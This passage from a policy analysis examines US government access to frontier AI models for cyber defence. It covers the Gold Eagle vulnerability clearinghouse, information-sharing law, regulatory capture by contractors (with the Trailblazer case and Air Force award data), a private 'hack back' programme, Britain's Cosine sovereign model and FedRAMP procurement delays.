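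Small operators could also benefit. Bob Costello, formerly CISA's chief information officer, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that shared findings could "level the playing field" for local governments that cannot look for flaws themselves. A clear alert about which pump controller to disconnect would help a town more than an account on a frontier model would, but someone has to send the alert to towns that never asked for it.

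### Analysts and the Treasury's lead

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling software flaws, told Cybersecurity Dive that the CERT Coordination Center had too few analysts for a programme of this size. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months.

Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic reported about 3,500 flaws to open-source maintainers, or about 150 a week. If an analyst could handle five a week, an invented but not implausible figure, Anthropic's reports alone would keep 30 analysts busy. Gold Eagle's software should reduce the load by removing duplicates and passing on only some of the reports. But whoever chooses those reports has a lot of influence over which operators get help. For example, a flaw in software used by ten large banks may look more urgent than one in an old billing system used by 300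 small utilities.

The Treasury leads Gold Eagle partly because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. Moussouris objected that researchers and vendors had built up decades of trust with the CERT Coordination Center and CISA, whereas the Treasury had "neither the coordination mission nor those relationships". K&L Gates expects banks to be among the first organisations that Gold Eagle approaches. That could help community banks, since the Treasury already deals with the financial sector on cybersecurity. Water systems and hospitals usually look to the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Health and Human Services, neither of which helps run Gold Eagle. CISA covers every sector and could fill the gap if it has the staff.

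The Software Engineering Institute is under less pressure than the CMMC body was to raise money from the companies it serves. As a federally funded research and development centre, it must avoid conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private firms, so companies can show it sensitive information with less fear that a rival will profit. However, its sponsor is the Defense Department, and K&L Gates points out that it can legally work for another agency, such as the Treasury, only if the private sector cannot supply the work. If industry projects come to offer the same service, the Treasury may have to explain why it still needs the institute.

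If Gold Eagle also gives the White House control over who gets future models, as CNBC's source said, companies will have a much stronger reason to join it and might hesitate to criticise it.

### What a bank risks by reporting a flaw

If a community bank finds a serious flaw in its payment system and tells Gold Eagle, other banks with the same software benefit. But a regulator might ask why the flaw was there, and customers who later lose money might use the report to argue that the bank knew about it. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) includes a similar warning from a cybersecurity lawyer. The Treasury's lead role may add to the worry, because one of its bureaus, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.

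The main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. If its conditions are met, it shields companies from some lawsuits over what they share, exempts the information from public-records requests, preserves legal privilege and limits regulators' use of the information. K&L Gates cautions that these protections are not automatic. A lawyer cannot assume that a report sent through a university's website counts as sharing with the federal government. Contracts with suppliers may also forbid the bank to disclose the flaw.

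Outside researchers who find flaws have weaker protection. The Justice Department tells its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it.

These costs weigh more heavily on small banks. A large bank has lawyers who can structure a report to fit the act, while a small one may decide that it is cheaper not to report. Shane Barney, a former government security chief who now works for Keeper Security, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies needed clearer protection before they would volunteer unfixed flaws. His proposal would reduce free-riding by making it less risky to contribute. But if the protection were too broad, a bank could escape responsibility for a flaw it had neglected for years by reporting it.

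The act was due to expire on 30 September. The House passed an extension to 11 December, which the president was expected to sign, according to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). Even with that extension, the act's protection would end less than five months after Gold Eagle's launch. A security executive quoted in Alger's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (2026) called such short renewals counterproductive.

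Officials have warned that Gold Eagle depends on the act. When the act lapsed briefly in autumn 2025, however, the effect on sharing seemed limited, according to Computer Weekly. Companies probably expected Congress to restore it, so the lapse is weak evidence of what they would do if it disappeared for good. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* says that the government might still be able to run Automated Indicator Sharing without the act, but private companies might stop exchanging information. A clearinghouse could lose contributors in the same way, even if its software still worked.

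### Is a government clearinghouse needed?

Alex Stamos, chief security officer at Corridor, a company that secures AI-written code, thinks the government has no need to step in. "The private sector is doing a great job here," he told Cybersecurity Dive. He also argued that Congress had already given CISA the job of warning people about flaws. The administration had then cut CISA's staff, ended an important channel for working with industry and frozen many partnerships with operators. He thinks the administration should rebuild those relationships instead of creating a new body.

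Several industry projects support his case. Moussouris's Luta Security post, *Gold Eagle*, lists three that started within about a month. Akrites, from the Linux Foundation, coordinates the disclosure of flaws; Athena, from the software security firm Chainguard, organises findings; and Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat, sells fixes. Gold Eagle itself overlaps with all three. California has also announced its own programme to help find flaws in state systems and critical infrastructure.

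Moussouris agrees with much of the criticism. Gold Eagle can prevent duplicate scanning only among its participants, because other researchers will keep scanning what they like and writing directly to maintainers. A central store of unpatched flaws would also be a "bug jackpot" for an attacker. She mentions that CISA, which helps run the store, left keys to its Amazon cloud accounts in a public code repository for six months.

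But she thinks a well-run clearinghouse could check reports before they reach volunteers, remove duplicates and send each fix to everyone who needs it, which separate companies cannot easily do. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, doubts that checking reports is still much of a problem, since organisations have become better at separating real flaws from false ones. He sees more value in the government telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. Officials may know that a foreign intelligence service is targeting a certain kind of water controller, which no vendor can learn by scanning code.

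Stamos is persuasive about CISA but too generous to the private sector. Companies have found flaws very quickly, but open-source maintainers have yet to patch most of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Gold Eagle could add something important if its engineers write patches as well as rank them, but the government has not disclosed how many engineers Gold Eagle has.

Any central body is also limited in what it can decide. CISA's June directive ranks flaws by four criteria, and Moussouris says that at least two depend on the organisation. For example, a flaw may be urgent for a bank whose system faces the internet but minor for a hospital that keeps the same system on an isolated network. The clearinghouse can establish for everyone whether criminals are already using a flaw. It would do best to supply facts of that kind and let operators decide the final order of repairs, though a hospital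 with no security staff will also need help setting that order.

Having so many projects creates extra work. Lorenc expects "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". A large software company can assign someone to each project, but a volunteer maintainer may get reports from several projects and have to work out that they all describe the same bug. CISA says that Gold Eagle supplements the private efforts, and Lorenc and other organisers hope to cooperate with it. A modest first step would be to agree on one reference number for each flaw and one contact for each maintainer.

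No results from Gold Eagle since August are publicly known, including how many flaws it has received, confirmed or helped to patch. Moussouris had urged the government to record repair rates and times to patch from the start, "or nobody will know if it helped". Without those numbers or a list of participants, both exclusion and low take-up remain possible. Low take-up seems the more likely problem among people who find flaws, because contributing brings legal risk and most finders will still go to the vendor first. Exclusion is a greater danger with early warnings, since members benefit from hearing before others do.

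### Whom the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure represents

Officials can consult industry groups, such as the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, to learn what operators need from Gold Eagle. The Alliance's name does not show whom it represents, since it would fit a group of twenty national companies or one of thousands of local utilities.

An infrastructure group can represent most customers but very few operators. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and fewer than a tenth of them serve roughly four-fifths of the people these systems supply. An alliance of the largest systems could truthfully say that its members supply most of the country, yet it might have little idea how a town of 3,000 people with one part-time technician would handle a three-day patching deadline.

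To judge whether the alliance speaks for the sector, an official would need to know its members' sizes and sectors, its dues and how it elects its board. A flat fee might keep small utilities out, as SEMATECH's minimum fee did with small chipmakers. If votes are weighted by dues, small utilities could join but still have no influence. If most members are large companies, their technical advice may still be excellent, but officials should also consult associations of small companies, such as the Independent Community Bankers of America.

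## Capture by established contractors

A contractor that runs an agency's classified network makes ordinary decisions about software and staff that can affect who gets a frontier model, even if it does not lead an industry group. Governments have good reasons to rely on such firms, so finding a contractor at every stage of a programme is poor evidence of capture. An investigator also has to show that the industry steered the programme away from the public interest.

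### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries often want regulation, because a government can give them money or keep out their competitors. Many economists had assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures, but Stigler thought that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although it became the best-known source on the subject.

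Stigler's reasoning applies easily to early access. Suppose ten security vendors have a model their competitors lack. Each gains a great deal and so has a strong reason to lobby for a short list. Thousands of water utilities each lose something smaller, and many do not know they are losing it, so he would expect the vendors to get the short list they want.

But a motive does not prove that anyone acted on it. A retrospective in ProMarket criticises Stigler for overclaiming when he wrote "as a rule". Stigler also encouraged researchers to infer a regulation's purpose from its effects, and Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) shows how this can go wrong. An economist noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a cotton dust rule once they complied with it, and he inferred that they liked the rule because its cost kept out newcomers. He may have been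 right, but the rule could also have survived because American institutions make any change difficult, or because the public supported it.

Their other example is an 1892 letter in which a railroad lawyer advised a client not to try to abolish the new railroad regulator. He predicted that the regulator would increasingly take the railroads' view as it got older. The letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof of capture.

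Carpenter and Moss call regulation captured when it is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself", in the words quoted by New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* An investigator therefore has to establish three things:

1. a defensible statement of the public interest;
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
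3. action by the industry that caused the shift, and an intention to cause it.

Reasonable people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that investigators look for it in statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. There is no such statute for early access, and the nearest substitute is Executive Order 14409. Its clause on small operators supports protecting them, but not giving each of them a model.

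Capture can also be weak or strong. Under weak capture, an industry makes a programme less useful, but the public is still better off with the programme than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped or replaced the programme. If contractors captured an early access programme, the capture would probably be weak, because hospitals would still receive patches from vendors that had the model.

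### Expertise, lobbying and pressure from governments

An official who wants to know which flaws in Windows are dangerous will ask Microsoft. Microsoft's advice may serve its own interests and still be correct. The official can check it by giving the same facts to an engineer with no stake in the answer, which is part of the case for the outside assessors that the Federation of American Scientists proposed.

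Lobbying is also compatible with good policy. When the Independent Community Bankers of America approached Glasswing members on behalf of small banks, it was pursuing its own members' interest, but it asked for something close to what the order later promised. If a large bank had asked officials to keep small banks out, and the officials had agreed without a security reason, that would be evidence of capture.

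RUSI warns that governments could capture AI companies, because each developer negotiates alone and has no shared standard to cite when officials want to change its product. The June shutdown showed that this danger is real. But Carpenter and Moss use "capture" to mean that an industry steers policy. Using the same word for both problems would lead to the wrong remedy, because protecting developers from official pressure does not protect a programme from capture by firms.

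Pressure from officials and a developer's commercial interest can be hard to separate in practice. A developer might give in to officials partly because it hopes for government contracts. Both sides would then gain from an arrangement that leaves out small operators, and an investigator would need to know who proposed it.

### How a contractor can shape access without a rule

Suppose an agency wants a frontier model to check the software on one of its classified networks. The contractor that already runs the network has several ways to influence which company installs the model, even though no rule requires the agency to use a particular company.

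An established contractor may help to write the requirements. Agency staff will naturally ask it what the model has to do, and it may answer that the model must work with the contractor's own monitoring software. That could be true and still rule out most rivals. Acquisition Talk's *Data on SBIR, open topics, and the defense industry* (2021) argues that when the government defines a requirement first, its market research narrows to small improvements by the large contractors it already uses. Federal conflict-of-interest rules generally stop a company from writing a specification and then supplying the product, but they are harder to apply to informal advice.

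The contractor also has cleared staff and approved premises. A rival without them needs a sponsor, and the agency may see little reason to sponsor a second company when the first can start right away.

The contractor's engineers connect the model to the agency's network and decide which records it can read and which users can send it questions. After a year, a rival would have to learn or rebuild all of this, so the agency may keep the contractor even if the rival charges less.

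Switching can be harder still if the contractor owns the data interfaces, the agreed formats through which systems exchange information. Other companies may then have to pay to connect their models, or may be unable to connect at all. The Pentagon has had a similar problem with the F-35 fighter, because it did not acquire all the technical data it needs to maintain the aircraft without the manufacturer. An agency can avoid this by buying the rights at the start or insisting on an open interface, but both cost money before they bring any benefit.

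Finally, the contractor may employ former officials. The Government Accountability Office counted about 1,700 former senior and acquisition officials working for 14 large defence contractors in 2019. These people know how an agency makes decisions and whom to call. They also know what its users need, which can make the product better. An official who favours a company and then joins it is more worrying than one who joins a company they never dealt with, so when officials moved and what they had decided about the company matter more than how many moved.

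All of these advantages have an innocent use, and together they could give one contractor control over access even if nobody intended it. The agency's dependence would be worth fixing even then, but it would be capture only if the contractor had set out to distort the programme, for instance by proposing a requirement it knew to be unnecessary.

### Trailblazer and ThinThread

The National Security Agency's Trailblazer programme is a good test because it involved classified work, large contractors and a rival system from inside the agency. By 2000 the NSA was struggling to make sense of the growing volume of internet traffic it could collect. A small team of its staff had built a prototype called ThinThread to filter and analyse that traffic. The agency's leaders preferred Trailblazer, a much larger programme that they planned to build mostly from commercial technology and have working by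 2009.

In 2002 the NSA awarded a $280 million contract to a team led by Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) to build a demonstration version of Trailblazer. Boeing, Computer Sciences Corporation and Booz Allen Hamilton also took part. Michael Hayden, the agency's director at the time, told a Senate hearing in 2005 that Trailblazer was several hundred million dollars over budget and years late. The NSA abandoned it the following year, and press estimates put the total cost above $1 billion. ThinThread's developers have said their prototype cost about $3 million, but a prototype should cost far less than a system for the whole agency.

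Three of those developers retired in October 2001. In September 2002 they and a fourth person, Roark, complained of waste, fraud and abuse to the Pentagon's inspector general, according to the Cato Institute. Thomas Drake, a senior manager still at the agency, became the main source for the audit that followed.

The result was the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004). A redacted version first became public in June 2011, after the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) requested it, according to Government Executive's *A Whistleblowing Precedent* (2011). The auditors found that the NSA was using resources inefficiently on a system that could not fully exploit the available intelligence. They also warned that the agency might be building a less capable system that would "take longer and cost significantly more to develop",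 as quoted in POGO's *Inspector General’s Report Backs NSA Whistleblower’s Allegations of Waste*.

Other reviewers had found similar problems. In July 2001, a team of outside technologists examined the programme at the request of a congressional committee and thought it poorly executed. In September 2004, the NSA's own inspector general reported excessive labour rates for contractor staff and improperly based cost increases in a Trailblazer support contract. That report is the most direct public evidence that contractors were overpaid.

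The NSA disputed much of the Pentagon audit. Its director replied that the world's most advanced cryptologic experts had assessed the situation and were confident in the agency's approach. Managers rejected two of the recommendations outright and called parts of the draft wrong or misleading. The auditors stood by most of their work and noted that many interviewees had asked to remain anonymous for fear of reprisal.

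ThinThread was not ready either. NSA evaluators who tested it in March 2002 found no user manual, no programme plan and no clear goals, and they could not say how its success would be judged. Users could get help only if they knew someone on the team. A sensible manager could therefore have hesitated to deploy ThinThread across the agency, though fixing these faults would surely have cost much less than Trailblazer did.

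The redactions cover the amount the complainants said Trailblazer had wasted, its estimated development cost, and most of the recommendations and detailed findings. The evaluators wrote that no technical issues would prevent ThinThread from doing something, but the censor removed what that was. The Department of Defense Inspector General still lists the full report as classified.

| Part of the Carpenter and Moss test | Public evidence on Trailblazer | Met? |
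|---|---|---|
| Defensible public interest | A 1996 law requires agencies to compare the costs and returns of alternative computer systems; Congress wanted faster progress on digital networks | Yes |
| Shift away from it, towards industry | The audit's findings on cost and capability; excessive labour rates on one contract | In part |
| Industry's action and intent | Contract awards, and officials who had worked for a contractor | No |

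The second part is only half met because waste harms the public without necessarily serving a contractor's interest. SAIC and its partners earned money from Trailblazer, as the winners of any large contract would. To show a shift, an investigator would need to know whether the NSA repeatedly chose contractors over better alternatives. The redacted pages may contain that comparison.

Suspicion about the third part centres on people who moved between the NSA and SAIC, the eventual winner. William Black, Hayden's deputy, oversaw Trailblazer. He had spent most of his career at the NSA before leaving for SAIC in 1997, and he returned in 2000. No public document shows that SAIC used this connection to shape the programme or that Black favoured the company. Hayden had his own reasons to look outside the agency, since he thought it had fallen behind commercial technology. The September 2001 attacks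 then brought in money and made speed more important.

Trailblazer is therefore only weak evidence of capture, though it is strong evidence of waste. Drafts of the requirements, the scoring of the bids and the contractors' correspondence with officials could change that assessment, but none of these records is public after more than twenty years.

### Open and conventional awards in the US Air Force

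An agency can lock itself in with familiar suppliers even when nobody is lobbying. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence, from a study of the Air Force's research awards to small businesses. In the conventional competitions, officials specified what they wanted, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 the Air Force also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought it might need.

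Firms that win awards may be better than firms that lose, so comparing all winners with all losers would be misleading. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the resulting ranking decided who got an award. The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, comparing firms just above the cutoff with firms just below it, which should be similar apart from the award. Their main sample contained 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award.

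| Later outcome | Effect of winning an open award | Effect as a share of the sample average |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the small-business scheme | +11.4 percentage points | 69% |
| Venture capital investment | +12 percentage points | 178% |
| At least one patent | +8.9 percentage points | 79% |
| A highly original patent | +7 percentage points | 194% |

Winning a conventional award had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, but it did make a firm more likely to win another small-business award, an effect the researchers call lock-in. Open awards did not have this effect in their first six years. A firm can become good at winning research awards without ever making something the military buys.

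Open competitions attracted younger firms with fewer defence contracts, but the result seems to have depended on how the Air Force defined its topics as well as on which firms applied. Howell and colleagues found benefits even among firms that had previously applied to conventional competitions. Winning a less specific conventional topic also led to more patenting.

If officials running an early access programme specify a narrow product, they may keep hearing from the same firms, and an outsider could easily mistake the resulting list of firms for capture. A broader request could remedy this. For example, an agency could ask for ways to protect rural hospitals from AI-enabled attacks instead of a scanner that fits its existing contractor's system.

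The study's results are most reliable for firms near the cutoff, although they were similar in the whole sample. All the applicants were small businesses, so the study did not measure lock-in among large contractors such as Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Openness helped most among firms outside the defence sector. None of the projects was classified, and a classified network may need a precise specification because a mistake could expose secrets. One of the researchers worked for the Air Force, which gave the team unusual knowledge of the scheme but made it somewhat less independent of the reform it was judging.

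### What AI policy experts feared in 2024

Before governments began choosing who could use frontier models, people concerned about capture in AI policy mostly worried about weak regulation. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). The experts feared that companies would prevent rules, weaken them or make them favour some goals over others. They mentioned agenda-setting, by which companies influence what officials discuss, in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy in 13, and companies' influence on academic research in 10.

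The interviews are a good guide to where investigators might look, but they record opinions about influence, not its measured effect. They are also partly out of date, because a company that shaped policy in 2024 might have hoped to avoid restrictions, while a company in 2026 could also profit from them if it is on the list and its competitors are not. Agenda-setting is still relevant, because the firms that officials invited to discuss the framework in August could influence which problems it addresses, even if they don't ask for special treatment.

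### Companies' proposals to Washington

In August, technology companies were pitching ideas to the administration to keep federal contracts flowing, according to Tucker. This shows a commercial motive but not capture, since companies with billions of dollars in government business routinely propose ways to keep it, and some of the proposals may be good. Evidence of capture would have to show that a company made a proposal that narrowed access, that officials adopted it, and that it made small operators less safe. No public record connects these steps for any company.

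The June shutdown shows how easy it is to infer capture by looking only at effects, as Stigler recommended, without evidence of intent. Amazon's researchers reported the weakness in Fable 5, and two weeks later OpenAI's approved customers reportedly got GPT-5.6 through Amazon's cloud service. This sequence might suggest that Amazon engineered the restrictions, but there is no evidence that its researchers wanted the models withdrawn. Security researchers are supposed to report weaknesses, and the shutdown presumably cost Amazon business because it also sells access to Anthropic's models.

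The early lists are also inconclusive. Most of Glasswing's launch partners were large technology companies, which is as consistent with Anthropic's explanation as with capture, because flaws in those companies' products affect almost everyone. A list that left out a major vendor at a competitor's request would be much harder to explain without capture.

### The offensive cyber programme

On 12 August the president created a programme in which private companies will break into the computers of foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) allows companies to secretly collect information or to disrupt and destroy a group's systems. Officials from the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security must approve each operation in writing. The idea goes back to the March cyber strategy,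 which included a promise to "unleash the private sector" (Paul, Weiss, *White House Establishes Program to Allow Private Sector to Engage in Certain*).

The memorandum shows how entry standards can favour established contractors. Officials had 60 days to set minimum standards for technical skill, secure premises, vetted staff and "proven performance of cyber operations". American law has long barred companies from hacking back at criminals, so a firm that can prove its performance will usually have done such work for a government. The memorandum does not give anyone a frontier model, but a company with permission to carry out cyberattacks would have an obvious use for one.

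Requiring experience is still defensible, because a company that breaks into the wrong hospital's network could kill someone. Officials could reduce incumbents' advantage by letting newcomers prove themselves on a test network.

The memorandum also lets the departments require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits if it breaks its contract. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) describes the bond as mandatory, but the memorandum leaves the choice to the departments. As a fixed cost, a bond would burden small firms most. Legal risk could too, since one lawsuit could ruin a small specialist. Cooley warns that victims might still be able to sue under American anti-hacking law, and that a US contract gives no protection from foreign prosecutors.

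However, the memorandum explicitly requires eligibility criteria that let both large companies and "smaller, more agile companies" take part. That is a clearer promise to small firms than anything in Executive Order 14409, and investigators can compare the eventual list with this stated aim.

Companies in the programme may also sign commercial agreements with other businesses and state and local agencies. A bank could pass information about an attack to a participating contractor, which could then propose an operation to the government. The contractor would then have some influence over whose attackers the government pursues first. Contractors must disclose these agreements to the government, but the memorandum does not require anyone to publish them.

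Soon after the memorandum was published, CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* observed that it lacked details that would decide whether the effort worked. DiMolfetta's (2026) *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* reported that in mid-October the administration was still looking for people to lead the programme and had not settled how it would pay companies or protect them legally. The list of participants is not public, so it is too early to say that the programme has shifted to serve anyone's interests. Its first status report is due to White House officials by 8 February 2027 and may not become public.

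### Britain's sovereign-model coalition

Cosine, a London start-up, is building Lumen Sovereign, which it presents as Britain's first sovereign frontier model, meaning one under British control. The major defence contractors Babcock, BAE Systems and Thales UK, along with banks and telecoms companies, have signed memoranda of understanding. They will help shape the model's uses, security requirements and governance while it is still being developed, according to The Next Web's *Britain's Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE*.

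The Cosine coalition shows how established contractors could capture a programme by writing its requirements. If BAE and Thales describe what a secure model must do, the answer may suit companies with classified networks and large security teams. IT Brief UK's *Cosine assembles UK coalition for sovereign AI model* (2026) names no hospital, water company or local authority among the members. Such organisations might want something much simpler, such as a low price and a telephone number to call when the model reports a serious flaw.

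The choice of advisers is a public matter because public money and equipment are involved. The government selected Cosine for its £500 million Sovereign AI programme, and the company plans to train a model entirely on Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* reported that Cosine aimed to deliver the model in late 2026.

Even so, the evidence of capture is weak. A three-year-old start-up leads the project, and the contractors are its prospective customers, so it has good reason to ask what they need. The memoranda cover only the design phase and do not show that members will get the model first or can keep others out. Cosine also says its platform can run entirely on a customer's own computers, according to Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain's first sovereign frontier model* (2026). This could make customers less dependent on a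 contractor if they have the machines and staff to run it.

The British government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* includes a challenge to connect data and frontier AI across defence systems. A smaller company could win that work and build the interfaces that an established contractor might otherwise own. How open the competition is in practice will depend on how the Ministry of Defence words the challenge and whether the winner must let other companies connect to what it builds.

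## Procurement delay and whom it favours

A slow purchase can favour established contractors even if its requirements are sensible. Agencies can rarely use a new frontier model on the day of its release, because they first have to find the money, sign a contract and check the product's security. A company that already has an earlier product through this process can skip much of the wait.

### From a model's release to its use

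Suppose an agency that runs a benefits website wants to use a newly released model to look for flaws in the site's code. It first needs money. Congress approves most agencies' budgets one year at a time and often late, and the stopgap budgets used in the meantime generally rule out new projects. If the agency did not budget for the model, it has to wait or take money from something else.

Next it needs a contract. Writing one from scratch is slow, so officials prefer to place an order under an existing agreement with settled terms, called a contract vehicle. Software companies often use a reseller to sell through these vehicles. OpenAI (2026), for example, told agencies they could buy from it directly or through Carahsoft.

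Agencies must usually let companies compete for all but small purchases. A losing bidder can protest to GAO, which has 100 days to decide, and a prompt protest normally stops work on the contract until then. In recent years about half of these protests have brought the protester some relief, usually because the agency agreed to correct something. Bidders can also sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which has no such deadline. Companies generally cannot protest smaller orders under an existing contract vehicle, which gives officials another reason to choose a company that is already on one.

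The product also needs a security authorisation, official approval to handle government data. For cloud services, including most frontier models, this comes through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), run by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's main purchasing agency. A senior official at the agency buying the product must then accept the risk of using it. Finally, engineers connect the model to the agency's logins and code, and staff learn what information they may give it and how to check its answers.

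Some of these steps can overlap, but a newcomer may find that two of them depend on each other. Agencies may want an authorised product before they sign a contract, while the company may need a customer before it can get the authorisation. *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs addressed this in July by clarifying that a company can win one of its cloud contracts without already having FedRAMP certification.

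### When a delay is worth having

A delay is worth having if someone uses the time to learn something that could change the decision. An assessor who spends three weeks checking whether one customer could read another's data is making the product safer. Judges who spend three months on a protest may find that officials scored a bid wrongly. But a product is no safer because its application sat in a queue for a year while the office had too few reviewers.

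Outsiders can easily confuse the time an application spends waiting for review with the time the review takes, since a nine-month authorisation might consist of eight months' waiting and one month's work. More reviewers would shorten the wait without weakening the review. Agencies can also duplicate useful work, for instance when five of them separately check the same data centre.

Procurement delay is unfair when it holds some companies up longer than others, and established contractors usually wait less. Suppose, using invented figures, that a scanning tool would earn its maker $100,000 a month from federal customers, after running costs, and would be out of date after 24 months. An established contractor can add the tool to an already authorised platform, while a newcomer has to get its first authorisation.

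| Seller | Cost of approval | Wait | Profit over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established contractor | $50,000 | 1 month | $2.25 million |
| Newcomer | $1 million | 12 months | $200,000 |
| Newcomer, with a longer queue | $1 million | 15 months | Loss of $100,000 |
| Newcomer, with cheaper approval | $300,000 | 12 months | $900,000 |
| Newcomer, with faster approval | $1 million | 3 months | $1.1 million |

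If the wait were three months longer, the newcomer would make a loss instead of a small profit, so it would probably never apply. Cutting the wait by nine months would help it more than cutting the cost by $700,000. Approval costs the same whatever a firm's size, so a smaller newcomer earning only $50,000 a month would lose $400,000 on the original terms.

### FedRAMP before the reform

The White House budget office set up FedRAMP in 2011 so that agencies could share one security review of a product instead of each doing their own. This worked for products that completed the process. A 2019 GAO audit found that the 24 largest agencies had granted 390 authorisations by June 2017 and 926 by July 2019. By April 2023 they had granted 1,478, according to GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024). These covered about 300 products, or roughly five authorisations per product, so a company that completed the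 process could spread its cost over several customers.

GAO questioned 13 cloud providers, and the eight that reported their costs had spent an estimated $300,000 to $3.7 million each on getting approved. One small business put its cost at $3 million, including labour, outside assessors and changes to its infrastructure. The sample is small. Some of the lower estimates also leave out staff time, so the true costs were probably higher.

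A company also needed an agency to sponsor it, unless a board of officials from three departments chose to review its product. Sponsorship cost the Department of Veterans Affairs about $380,000 per product. An agency could avoid most of the cost of the review by waiting for another to sponsor the product, which is the free-rider problem again. An agency willing to pay had good reason to pick a supplier it already knew.

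FedRAMP (2025) later reported that the system was close to failing by late 2024. Final authorisation took more than a year and sometimes nearly two. Almost 90 products were waiting, and the year's plan was to finish 50. A newcomer that managed to find a sponsor could expect the whole process to take two to three years. The board's route had been closed for nearly a year with nothing to replace it, a clear case of useless delay.

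The requirements had also pushed companies into building separate government versions of their products, which FedRAMP's managers thought were worse and more expensive than the commercial ones. A large company can afford to maintain two versions, but a start-up with 20 engineers may decide that selling to the government is not worth the trouble.

### What 20x has changed

In March 2025 GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the written description of a product's security with automated checks that a company's own systems run repeatedly. It also removes the need for a sponsor. The first pilot was open to anyone and drew 26 complete applications, but staff had reviewed only 13 when the pilot ended that September, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*. A government shutdown then stopped staff from meeting companies for six weeks.

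The second pilot was narrower, admitting only companies that had passed the first one, AI products on a priority list, and a few kinds of service that officials considered critical. FedRAMP received 14 qualifying applications and granted the first authorisations on 6 March 2026. Giving AI products priority was reasonable, since agencies wanted them, but it also gave companies with products on the list a lead over those that had to wait for the public opening.

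That opening came in August. FedRAMP now calls an authorisation a "certification", and its levels run from Class A to Class D. It began taking Class A applications on 3 August and applications for Classes B and C, roughly the old low and moderate levels, on 31 August (FedRAMP, 2026). Perplexity, an AI search company, won the first full Class C certification about nine weeks later (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*). Perplexity is not a traditional government contractor, but it is hardly a small business.

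Class A may matter more to small suppliers. A company can apply with a SOC 2 Type II report, a common commercial security audit that many start-ups already have. After it gets its first federal customer, it has 12 months to begin moving to a higher class. It can therefore earn some government revenue before it pays for the full process. This would have helped the newcomer in the invented example considerably.

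The FedRAMP marketplace listed 557 certified products on 22 November, up from 300 in April 2023, but only 37 had come through 20x. Most of the improvement so far is due to faster work on the older route. The programme completed 144 authorisations in the year to September 2025, a record according to FedRAMP's *Timeline*, and 131 of those used the older route. By July 2025 the total was already more than double the previous year's (GSA, 2025).

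The staff achieved this by dropping nearly everything else to clear the backlog. They also changed the purpose of the final review. Reviewers used to try to remove all of a product's risk themselves, but now they check whether agencies have the information they need to judge it. Some of the time saved may therefore be offset by extra work for agencies, which a small agency without a cloud specialist is less able to do.

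The marketplace lists about 70 products added in the previous month, although some may not yet be certified. They include Microsoft 365, Thomson Reuters and dozens of little-known products, which suggests that newcomers are getting in. The top level, Class D, is not yet open to them under 20x. FedRAMP plans to pilot it in late 2026 and offer it formally in early 2027. Until then, companies that won the old high-level authorisation, which covers law enforcement, emergency and health systems among others, keep their advantage in the most sensitive work.

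### JEDI

Litigation caused most of the delay to the Pentagon's Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract. In July 2018 the Pentagon invited bids to supply cloud computing to the whole military, for up to $10 billion over ten years. It planned to choose a single supplier because officials thought one would be simpler to manage.

FedRAMP also affected this competition, because bidders needed at least three American data centres already offering services with its authorisation. Oracle did not meet that condition and sued. In July 2019 the Court of Federal Claims found a legal flaw in the Pentagon's decision to choose a single supplier, but ruled against Oracle because it could not have won without meeting the data-centre condition.

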